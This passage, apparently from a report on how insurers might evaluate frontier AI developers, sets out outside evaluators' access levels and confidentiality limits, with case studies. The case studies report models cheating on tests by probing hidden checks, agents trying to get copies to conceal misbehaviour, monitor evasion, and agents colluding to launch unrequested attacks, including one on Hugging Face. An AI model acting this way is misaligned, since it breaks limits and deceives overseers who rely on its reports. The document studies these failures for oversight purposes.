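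The information covers the training data, the deployed system's configuration, and the developer's own evaluations and safeguards. A developer can disclose each of these in more or less detail. For evaluations, the least it could offer is a yes-or-no statement, as when OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. A fuller disclosure would give the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. The fullest would include complete reports and transcripts of the developer's attempts to make the model misbehave.

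Evaluators with three weeks or less usually don't have time to design new tests or rerun ones that failed. Under the European code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels (AL1, AL2 and AL3), each of which includes everything in the one before.

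| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, with or without filters and safety training; chain of thought; versions saved during training | Further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to the model's internal calculations; further training towards any goal; direct access to the filters |
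| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; hazardous topics included; subjects of safety training | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the contents; how the developer chose and cleaned them |
| Set-up | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data access | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
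| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and performance of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; data used in safety training; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. In their reading of the European code, AL1 is the minimum, AL2 matches the best developers have done so far, and AL3 goes further. Unlike Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, these access levels describe only what evaluators receive.

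AL2 gives evaluators no more information about training data than AL1 does, because Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had disclosed more. They also found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access. They worked from public documents, so private arrangements may go further. They think developers could clearly provide AL2 access today.

### Dangers that black-box tests miss

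Stephen Casper and colleagues made this argument earlier, in 2024, when they wrote that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Casper also co-authored Charnock's paper, which relies heavily on the earlier one. The concern in both is the false negative, a dangerous ability or flaw that the evaluator misses.

One kind of false negative comes from rare behaviour. Suppose a model will occasionally begin its reply to a forbidden request with a particular four-word opening that leads into a full answer, and that it gives each of those words a probability of 10 per cent. The chance of the whole opening is then:

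0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying with a request in a particular wording, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that reply. A million such requests from customers would produce about 100 of these replies, and more if the model also complies using different wording. With AL2, the evaluator can supply the opening, read the probability of each word and calculate the chance of the reply almost at once.

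A model can also have abilities hidden by refusals, because safety training can teach it not to explain something without removing the underlying knowledge. Evaluators who can train the model further on their own examples may be able to undo the refusals and test the abilities that remain, which gives a better estimate of the worst a determined user could get from it. White-box access may also help evaluators detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

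Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger, are harder still to find. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, so an evaluator will not find it by guessing. Charnock and colleagues note that reading the entire training set would not replace white-box access for finding backdoors, and that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access.

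Deeper access can also correct false alarms that would otherwise raise the developer's premium. But the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights are public, so an insurer cannot yet know how much these methods would reveal about a leading closed model.

### Testing the weights without holding them

An evaluator can have white-box access without possessing the weights. The developer can keep them on its own servers and let the evaluator send instructions through a restricted interface, or bring the evaluator to its premises. Either way, the evaluator can examine or alter the model's internal calculations and take away only the results.

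An insurer has good reason to prefer this, because holding a copy of the weights would create a second place to steal them from, and the insurer might then have to pay for the theft under its own policy. Evaluators are targets too. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but an organisation with about 50 staff would struggle to protect a file worth billions of dollars.

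Remote testing still carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that someone with grey-box access might work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, and that deeper access could in some circumstances let them reconstruct its weights. Even so, an insurer does not need to hold the weights to answer any of the main underwriting questions.

### Matching the access to the question

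OpenAI separates two of these questions in describing its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It distinguishes malicious people using the model from the model taking unauthorised action. An insurer needs different evidence for each. Charnock and colleagues do not discuss underwriting, so the table below is an inference from their levels and the cases described later.

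| Underwriting question | Least sufficient access | What evaluators would miss with less |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: how much harm could a customer do with the model? | AL2 | Abilities that only appear after further training; requests that nearly got past the filters |
| Unauthorised action: what might agents do that nobody asked for? | AL1 model access, including internal models, with AL2 details of tools and data access, and records of real runs | Models that are not on sale; weaknesses in the software around the model |
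| Theft of weights: could someone copy them? | No model access; security tests, access logs and staff interviews, plus the AL3 rules on staff access | Controls that exist only on paper |
| Copyright claims: who could sue over the training data? | AL3 information on training data, with searches of it, plus licences and records of purchase | Works that the model learned from but does not repeat |
| Undisclosed incidents: what has already gone wrong? | No model access; incident files, logs and staff interviews across the company | Incidents that the developer left out or had not noticed |

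AL1 may be enough for an insurer to refuse cover for misuse, because getting a dangerous answer with ordinary queries would show that the safeguards are weak. If evaluators get no dangerous answers this way, the insurer needs AL2, because that result is poor evidence of safety.

The last row shows a gap in the access levels. AL3 gives evaluators full reports and transcripts of the developer's tests but does not mention files on individual incidents. The wider taxonomy lists only the types of incident a developer tracks. This may be enough for someone testing for dangerous abilities, but an insurer would have to ask for the incident files separately.

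### When the training data matter

Copyright is the clearest case of a question that needs more than access to the model. An evaluator can ask the model to continue a passage from a novel. If it does so word for word, the novel was probably in the training data, but it may have been there even if the model fails. The underwriter also wants to know how the developer got each work, which testing the model can't reveal. The developer could keep the data on its own servers and let the evaluator search it for a sample of titles, then have the evaluator check the licences for any it finds.

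Developers can remove hazardous content from the data before training. If a model never saw detailed instructions for growing a pathogen, a user may find it harder to get them out of it. An evaluator should also check whether this protection survives further training. The AI Security Institute found that this kind of filtering was effective in publicly available protein models, but not necessarily durable when someone trained the model further. Filtering might therefore lower the risk from ordinary customers much more than the risk from a thief who has the weights.

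Training data can also distort test results. Suppose 50 of the 200 questions in a safety test were in the training data with the right answers. The model passes all 50 and 60 per cent of the remaining 150, so it scores 140 out of 200, or 70 per cent. Its real pass rate on unfamiliar questions is 60 per cent. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the same problem makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Evaluators can avoid this by writing new questions or by searching the training data for the old ones. On a related point, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September 2026 to clarify which tests of the model's behaviour it had constructed after training.

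Training data are nearly useless for assessing theft of weights and undisclosed incidents, since they don't show, for example, who can log in to the servers. Records of how the developer trained the model are more useful, especially for assessing unauthorised action. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a check on whether training may suppress evidence of worse misbehaviour. If a developer penalised a model each time it caught the model cheating, the model might have learned to stop cheating or to avoid being caught, and an evaluator who saw only the finished model could not easily tell which.

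### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in June 2026, shows how much an evaluator can do with access close to AL1. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it access through a remote interface to the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting the model up as a coding agent, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

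METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. The model repeatedly cheated, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some tasks, the model exploited faults in the test to find out what the hidden checks tested for.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

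An evaluator who saw only the final scores might have reported a horizon of 270 hours and missed the cheating. The horizon helps estimate what the model could do, but the cheating was arguably the more important finding for an insurer. It is evidence that the model may break rules to finish a task, which bears directly on unauthorised action.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. It warned that later models that appeared to behave better might only be better at hiding misbehaviour, and that testing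 before release could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The chain of thought may also become less reliable. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that under adversarial conditions, models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, mostly when testers had instructed them to. An insurer that relies on a model's reasoning should therefore also ask for records of the model's actions.

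### The AI Security Institute's tests with filters off

The AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reports that the institute tested a pre-release version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

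OpenAI, by contrast, says its own evaluations show that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from a different simulation, with 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI's and the institute's results can both be right because the tasks were different. But an underwriter with only OpenAI's figures would probably have charged less to insure Astra than Sol, and one with only the institute's figures would have charged more.

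Neither figure of 29.2 or 6.3 per cent is the rate that customers would see, because customers use the model with its filters on. An insurer would want the same test both ways, to calculate what the filters contribute:

Share of attacks stopped = 1 − (rate with filters / rate without filters)

If the rate with filters were 1.5 per cent, for example, the filters would stop about 95 per cent of the attacks. The underwriter could use the lower rate for customers and the higher one for the developer's own tests, where staff often turn the filters off. AL1 is enough for this.

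The AI Security Institute's work also shows that testing can cause losses. In a separate case, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. OpenAI says the institute had deliberately enabled internet access to make the test realistic, and that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use.

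An insurer could cause a claim by having evaluators test a model with its filters removed. The policy would have to specify who pays for damage done during an inspection. Testing on the developer's premises would not remove the danger, because the largest incident of 2026 began in a developer's own test.

### What METR learned from records of the July attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what they found and what access they had.

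The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Over six days on the premises, they worked with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and with 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had made for themselves. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

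The investigators established from this that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them, after many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators did not need access to the weights to learn any of this.

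The investigators needed more records than OpenAI first supplied. On their first visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some from the first set, from agents that had used the message board. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. An insurer could use the same method whenever two sets of records should match, such as customer complaints and incident files.

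In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified some entries, apparently as small experiments. The investigators found no sign of larger deception but could not rule it out. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure. An insurer also has an interest in protecting these tools, because it may later have to use their records to decide whether it owes a payment.

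OpenAI also gave the three investigators free computing. They used about $400,000 worth, because the transcripts were far too long for them to read themselves. That is more than $20,000 per investigator per day on site, roughly ten times the daily pay of METR's most expensive advertised staff. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, did most of the reading. They made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably. An insurer without free computing would have to add this cost to the inspection, and should probably use another company's model for the reading.

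The agreed scope excluded several things an insurer would want to know: how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, whether OpenAI's repairs would be effective, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The investigation explains the agents' behaviour well, but without this information an underwriter could not have used it to set a renewal price.

### A reconstruction: inspecting OpenAI in June 2026

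Suppose an insurer had inspected OpenAI for 20 business days, from 1 to 26 June 2026. We can reconstruct what it might have found only from material that OpenAI, METR and others published at the time or later.

Public documents alone would have given it grounds for concern. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. On the last day of the inspection, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in it that the model had sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

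With AL1, the evaluators would probably have found much of what METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, including the high rate of cheating and the model's awareness of being tested. They could have told the underwriter to expect agents to break rules on difficult tasks. But if OpenAI had given them only the product, they would not have tested the research model behind most of the July attack. An insurer could have asked for internal models as well. All four companies had given METR access to their most capable internal models earlier in the year.

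AL2's extra model access would have added little, because the agents' abilities were not hidden. AL2's information on tools and data access could have helped much more. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a software store that did not keep its users apart, and they later communicated through it. A security specialist could have spotted this weakness without knowing how the model worked. However, AL2 covers the set-up of the deployed product, so the insurer would have needed to ask for the same details about OpenAI's internal tests.

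AL3 might have brought the evaluators close to a direct warning. Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Some evidence existed, then, before the inspection began. But AL3 covers transcripts of evaluations, not of training. The evaluators would also have had to request training records and search them themselves, because OpenAI's staff had not noticed the boards and so could not have reported them. White-box study of the model would probably have helped least.

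Even with every record, the evaluators could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. They would have been searching an enormous number of transcripts without knowing what to look for, whereas METR knew that an attack had taken place and roughly when. They might have reported the message boards as one of dozens of oddities.

The inspection would also have come too early. According to OpenAI, an agent first gained administrator control of the shared store on 26 June, the day the inspection would have ended. The tests that led to the attack began on 7 July. A single visit would have missed both, but an embedded evaluator might have seen them. The most the insurer could realistically have done in June was to make cover conditional on OpenAI separating the agents properly, watching for messages between them, and reporting any that appeared. If OpenAI had met those conditions, the attack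 might well have failed early.

### Measuring what each level adds

This reconstruction was made with hindsight, and METR's cases involve different models and questions. To find out how much each level of access adds, an insurer would have to give separate teams different levels of access to the same developer at the same time.

Four teams of similar skill could work with the same number of days and computing budget. One team each would have AL1, AL2 and AL3 access. The fourth would have AL1 access plus incident files and records of how agents had behaved in training and internal use. The organisers would already know of some faults from incidents the developer had never published, and could plant others. Each team would independently report the faults it found and the premium it would charge. The organisers would then count the real faults and false alarms, and record any changes in premium.

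The AI Security Institute has run a similar experiment on a smaller question, using an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A cheaper version for insurers would take one team through the levels in order and have it record a premium before each new disclosure. The result would be harder to interpret, because the team would also learn from spending more time on the job.

Comparing the AL3 team with the team that has the records would be the most useful to an insurer. If the team with the records found more of the real faults, insurers could use their bargaining power to get the incident files first and seek white-box access later.

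## How confidentiality claims limit access, and what can be shared despite them

If an insurer asks for incident files, the developer can object that they describe training methods, name customers, explain how to carry out an attack, or contain admissions that would help someone sue the company. Some of these objections are much stronger than others, and a precaution that addresses one may not address another.

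Confidentiality agreements tend to be broad. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with outside testers. These contracts define confidential information to include the tester's own findings, the terms of the contract, and almost anything the tester learns about the company. Testers may use this information only to do their work for OpenAI. They may publish research for noncommercial purposes if OpenAI approves the text in writing.

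Underwriting is a commercial purpose, so an insurer could not buy a tester's findings without OpenAI's consent or a contract of its own. Under one of the excerpts, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then most findings about a model would be too old to affect a premium.

### Trade secrets and the security of weights

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A frontier developer's trade secrets might include a method of choosing training data or a way to get more out of the same computers. A competitor could copy some of these from a page of notes, so developers have good reason to guard the details. But a company does not usually lose legal protection by showing a trade secret to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential. A trade secret claim is therefore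 a stronger reason to limit who reads the files than to refuse access.

If a developer refuses access, the insurer can't see the training records, which may show whether a model learned to hide misbehaviour, or the list of data sources, which it needs to judge copyright claims. From that list, it has to learn whether the developer used particular works and had a licence for them. Secrecy about that mostly protects the developer from copyright holders. The developer could still withhold the exact mixture of books, code and web pages, which a competitor would value but an underwriter doesn't need.

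Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will receive relevant code and datasets and the results of training runs, and will be able to query versions of models saved during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This would reveal a good deal about OpenAI's methods. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Intellectual property could cover most of what an evaluator wants to see, so Apollo's access depends heavily on who decides when that exception applies.

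Developers have the strongest case for confidentiality when refusing to hand over a copy of the weights, which an insurer does not need. Their security records are harder to share because a thief would want them too. To judge the risk of theft, an inspector has to know how the developer stores the weights, who can log in, and which weaknesses earlier tests found. The developer could reasonably refuse to email these records but has much less reason to stop a security specialist from reading them on the premises. The underwriter needs only the specialist's conclusion, for example that testers reached a computer holding the weights in 3 attempts out of 20.

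### Dangerous capabilities and the Gallagher Re report

A record of a successful test can contain instructions for making a pathogen or a working attack on widely used software. Developers are right to keep those details from underwriters, who could not use them. An underwriter needs to know how often the model gave dangerous help, how much skill the user needed, and how much damage might follow. A specialist can read the full record and report this to the underwriter.

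A confidentiality claim becomes harder to judge when the developer restricts the model itself. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos only to vetted partners, through Project Glasswing, because the model could reportedly find and exploit software flaws. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, responded in June with *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a report by Pocock, the firm's global head of cyber security. He asked what it means for reinsurers when a developer keeps its most capable models from the people who evaluate them.

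He answered that underwriters would have to guess. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," he said, according to Global Reinsurance. Insurers would charge extra for their uncertainty and treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. That could push more customers towards the same few models and make simultaneous losses more likely.

The extra charge can be substantial. Suppose an insurer offers $100 million of cover to each of two developers. The careful one has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim each year and the careless one has a 5 per cent chance, so their expected losses are $1 million and $5 million. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it might charge each $3 million before expenses. The careful developer then pays $2 million a year more than its expected losses, and the careless one pays $2 million less. Once the careful developer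 lets evaluators in, the insurer has reason to suspect the one that still refuses. But a careful developer may also refuse if protecting a secret is worth more to it than the $2 million a year it would save, so a refusal is weak evidence of carelessness.

Gallagher Re's own evidence weakens Mythos as an example. The AI Security Institute had tested the model and published its findings. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), the institute also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, did about as well on the same hacking tests. Underwriters therefore had some independent evidence about Mythos and a comparable model they could test.

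Most of Gallagher Re's complaints about testing apply to unrestricted models too. It says that standard benchmarks measure how well a model performs, not how it fails, that developers train models on benchmark material, and that no current method shows whether many customers' systems would fail together. Several popular benchmarks no longer distinguish the leading models because scores are close to the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95 per cent on one science test, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98 per cent on one programming test. Buying access to both models would not solve this problem. Some better tests are cheap. One broad set cost just under $5,000 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, about a thousandth of the $5.5 million estimated earlier for a full inspection. These tests would help an insurer compare the products its customers use, but they would not show what happens inside the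 developer.

The best argument for restriction is that a leaked test result could do harm before anyone repaired the flaw. The report cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. The need for secrecy fades with time, though. Gallagher Re puts Chinese developers about six months behind American ones, so many details that are dangerous now may be widely available in six months. An insurer could accept a summary at first and receive the full results later, which would help it check whether its original price was sensible.

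### Customer data and share prices

Records of how people use a model contain private conversations, medical questions and companies' unpublished code. Privacy laws and customer contracts limit what the developer can pass on, and the people concerned never agreed to an insurance inspection. This is a strong reason to withhold names and complete conversations, but a weak one to withhold totals, such as how many accounts the developer closed for attempted misuse and how long it took to notice them.

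Incident totals will be too low if staff label dangerous conversations as harmless. An inspector could check the labels by reading a random sample of conversations after the developer has removed identifying details. Some privacy risk would remain, because a description of someone's illness or workplace can identify them without a name. That risk is lower for transcripts of the developer's own tests, which often involve no customers.

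An inspector may also learn of an unannounced model or a serious accident that would move share prices. Google's parent company is publicly traded, and news about a private developer can affect its listed suppliers and investors. This is a bigger problem with insurers than with most visitors, because insurers invest premiums in shares and bonds. An investment manager who heard about a failed inspection could be tempted to sell.

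Companies already manage the risk of insider trading when they show secret plans to lawyers, bankers and accountants. They record who has the information, forbid those people to trade, and keep them apart from colleagues who manage investments. An insurer could do the same for its inspectors. The risk may justify waiting to share a report more widely until the developer has made an announcement, but it is one of the weaker reasons for refusing an inspection.

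### Evidence for lawsuits

The fear of lawsuits is harder to address, because the developer may be right that sharing information will cost it money. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Both an underwriter and the state's lawyers would want OpenAI's files on such incidents.

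A confidentiality agreement does not keep documents from a court. Under one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, recipients may disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Giving files to an insurer therefore creates a second set that claimants can ask for, along with the inspector's notes and conclusions.

In the United States, legal privilege generally covers confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, and a related rule protects much of the work that lawyers and their experts prepare for expected litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts. A court may protect a lawyer's memo about a failed safety filter but still let claimants ask an engineer whether the filter failed. Showing a protected document to an outsider can end the protection, so a developer's lawyers may advise against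 sharing it even with a friendly insurer.

In cyber insurance, confidentiality claims can keep insurers from getting the information they need to set future prices, even from investigations they pay for. After a breach, the insurer often supplies the lawyer who oversees the technical investigation. The lawyer wants to limit what the victims can use in court, and Schwarcz and Wolff explain that some of these lawyers do not want anyone to record or share which safeguards the company had in place.

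Suppose investigators find that a hacker got in through an old account without multi-factor authentication. The lawyer asks for a spoken briefing and no written report. The company closes that account, but it has no document that would lead its engineers to look for others like it. The insurer's claims file records only unauthorised access, so the insurer can't later use this claim to work out which safeguards prevent losses.

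Losing evidence would be worse in frontier AI. An insurer that covers only a few developers might see one claim in ten years, so losing the details of that claim could mean losing a decade's evidence.

A developer could separate the facts from the legal advice. Engineers would write a factual record of every incident, including what the model did, which safeguards failed and what changed afterwards. Lawyers would analyse the company's liability in a separate document that the inspector would not see. The record would help both engineers and underwriters, but claimants could probably obtain it, however carefully the insurer handled it. For a developer facing a $1 billion lawsuit, a lower premium might not be worth that risk.

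### Why a developer may trust an insurer less than an auditor

An insurer that covers two competing developers will learn things about one that would help the other. Trout counts this as an advantage, because evaluators can use what they learn at one company at the next, but a developer may see it as a leak. Evaluators who see an ingenious training method will remember it even if they copy no files. The insurer could let its evaluators reuse their tests and general knowledge of faults but forbid them to discuss how any developer trains its models. It could also make them wait before evaluating a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for the assessors it announced in November 2026. For an insurer with five policyholders, long waiting periods would leave expensive staff with little to do.

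Large policies also involve many companies. If one broker places a policy with ten insurers, and each insurer buys protection from two different reinsurers, 31 organisations may want to see the inspection file. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99^31 = 27 per cent

If only one inspection team held the file, and it was as likely to leak it as any one company, the chance of a leak would be 1 per cent. The other companies would receive the team's rating, the conditions of cover and a short explanation. They would have to trust the team, though, and a reinsurer with $100 million at stake might insist on sending someone to read the file.

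The developer may worry most that the insurer will use what it disclosed against it after a loss. If it admits in March that agents sometimes escape their test environment, and an escape causes damage in June, the insurer might argue that the developer knew of the danger and failed to act. Keeping quiet is risky too, because insurers can often refuse a claim if the policyholder concealed something important. The insurer could reduce this fear by promising in the policy not to reject a claim because of anything the developer honestly disclosed. It could also set a deadline for repairs, much as Hartford did with defective boilers, to stop a developer from reporting a fault and then ignoring it.

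### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors rely on staff to tell them which files matter, so an inspection can fail if staff are afraid to talk. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers publicised a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the week after the company dismissed them. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question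 the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to revoke it.

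OpenAI says all three safety researchers it fired repeatedly broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In its 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also mentions a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter describes, but does not say what it was. METR declined to comment. Without details of the breach, outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

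If the researchers OpenAI dismissed did mishandle secrets, developers have more reason to fear leaks when their staff work closely with evaluators. If OpenAI punished them for cooperating, an insurer's inspector cannot expect frank answers from the remaining staff. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, the dismissals may discourage staff from cooperating, because the company has not explained publicly what the researchers did wrong. CNBC reports that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

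Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often critical of OpenAI, writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. He calls this a key early test. An insurer could write such rules into its policy, listing the subjects that staff may discuss with the inspector and forbidding the developer to punish anyone for an honest answer. These rules would not, and should not, protect an employee who sent files to an inspector's personal account.

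### What OpenAI agreed in November

Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will be able to sample transcripts, monitoring records and saved versions of the model from that run.

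The terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

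OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Standards are indeed lacking, as Anthropic has also acknowledged. But the rule on conversations would seriously hinder an insurer looking for unreported incidents. If an employee OpenAI had not approved came forward about one, the inspector would have to involve OpenAI before discussing it properly.

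### Matching precautions to claims

The table lists six ways to share information without handing it over outright. The assessments of what insurers must still take on trust with each one are inferences from the agreements above and from how the techniques work.

| Precaution | Claims it answers best | Record on frontier models | What the insurer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files on site | Trade secrets, weights, dangerous capabilities | METR and Redwood did this at OpenAI; new pilots agreed | The developer has supplied complete files |
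| A small, vetted team | Trade secrets, share prices, cover for competitors | Part of the same projects | Vetting has not removed the toughest critics |
| Tests that the developer runs to the inspector's design | Weights, customer data | Partial, through reviews of OpenAI's methods | The developer ran the right test on the right model |
| Redacted reports | Dangerous capabilities, customer data | Part of the new pilots | The missing passages would not change the price |
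| Secure computing | Weights, and the inspector's own test questions | Small systems only | The hardware works and the model is the one in use |
| Cryptographic proof | Weights, altered records | Small systems only | The proof covers every model that matters |

None of these arrangements fully addresses the fear of lawsuits. Reading files on site avoids creating another copy, but a court can still order the developer to produce the original.

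Staff from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will use OpenAI's devices and see a large number of transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

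Screening lets the developer reject people who ask awkward questions. An insurer could require a stated reason for every rejection and count the rejections. Transluce will do something similar for information requests by publicly reporting what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Such a record would help an underwriter distinguish a developer that declined 20 of 30 requests from one that declined two, even if both final reports reached the same conclusions.

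Developers have less experience running tests for someone else. The closest example involved gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the models could become if someone trained them to do harm. Few outside organisations had the equipment for this experiment, so OpenAI ran it itself, showed outsiders its methods and results over several weeks, and asked for recommendations. It changed the experiment in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. However, the outsiders were improving OpenAI's design, whereas an insurer would want to supply its own.

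An insurer could check such a test without watching all of it. Suppose the developer reports 10,000 results and has falsified 5 per cent of them. If the inspector picks 60 results at random and has the developer rerun those tests under observation, the chance of including at least one false result is:

1 − 0.95^60 = 95 per cent

This works if the tests give the same result each time. Models often answer differently on a second attempt, so the inspector would also need the original transcripts and have to compare overall rates.

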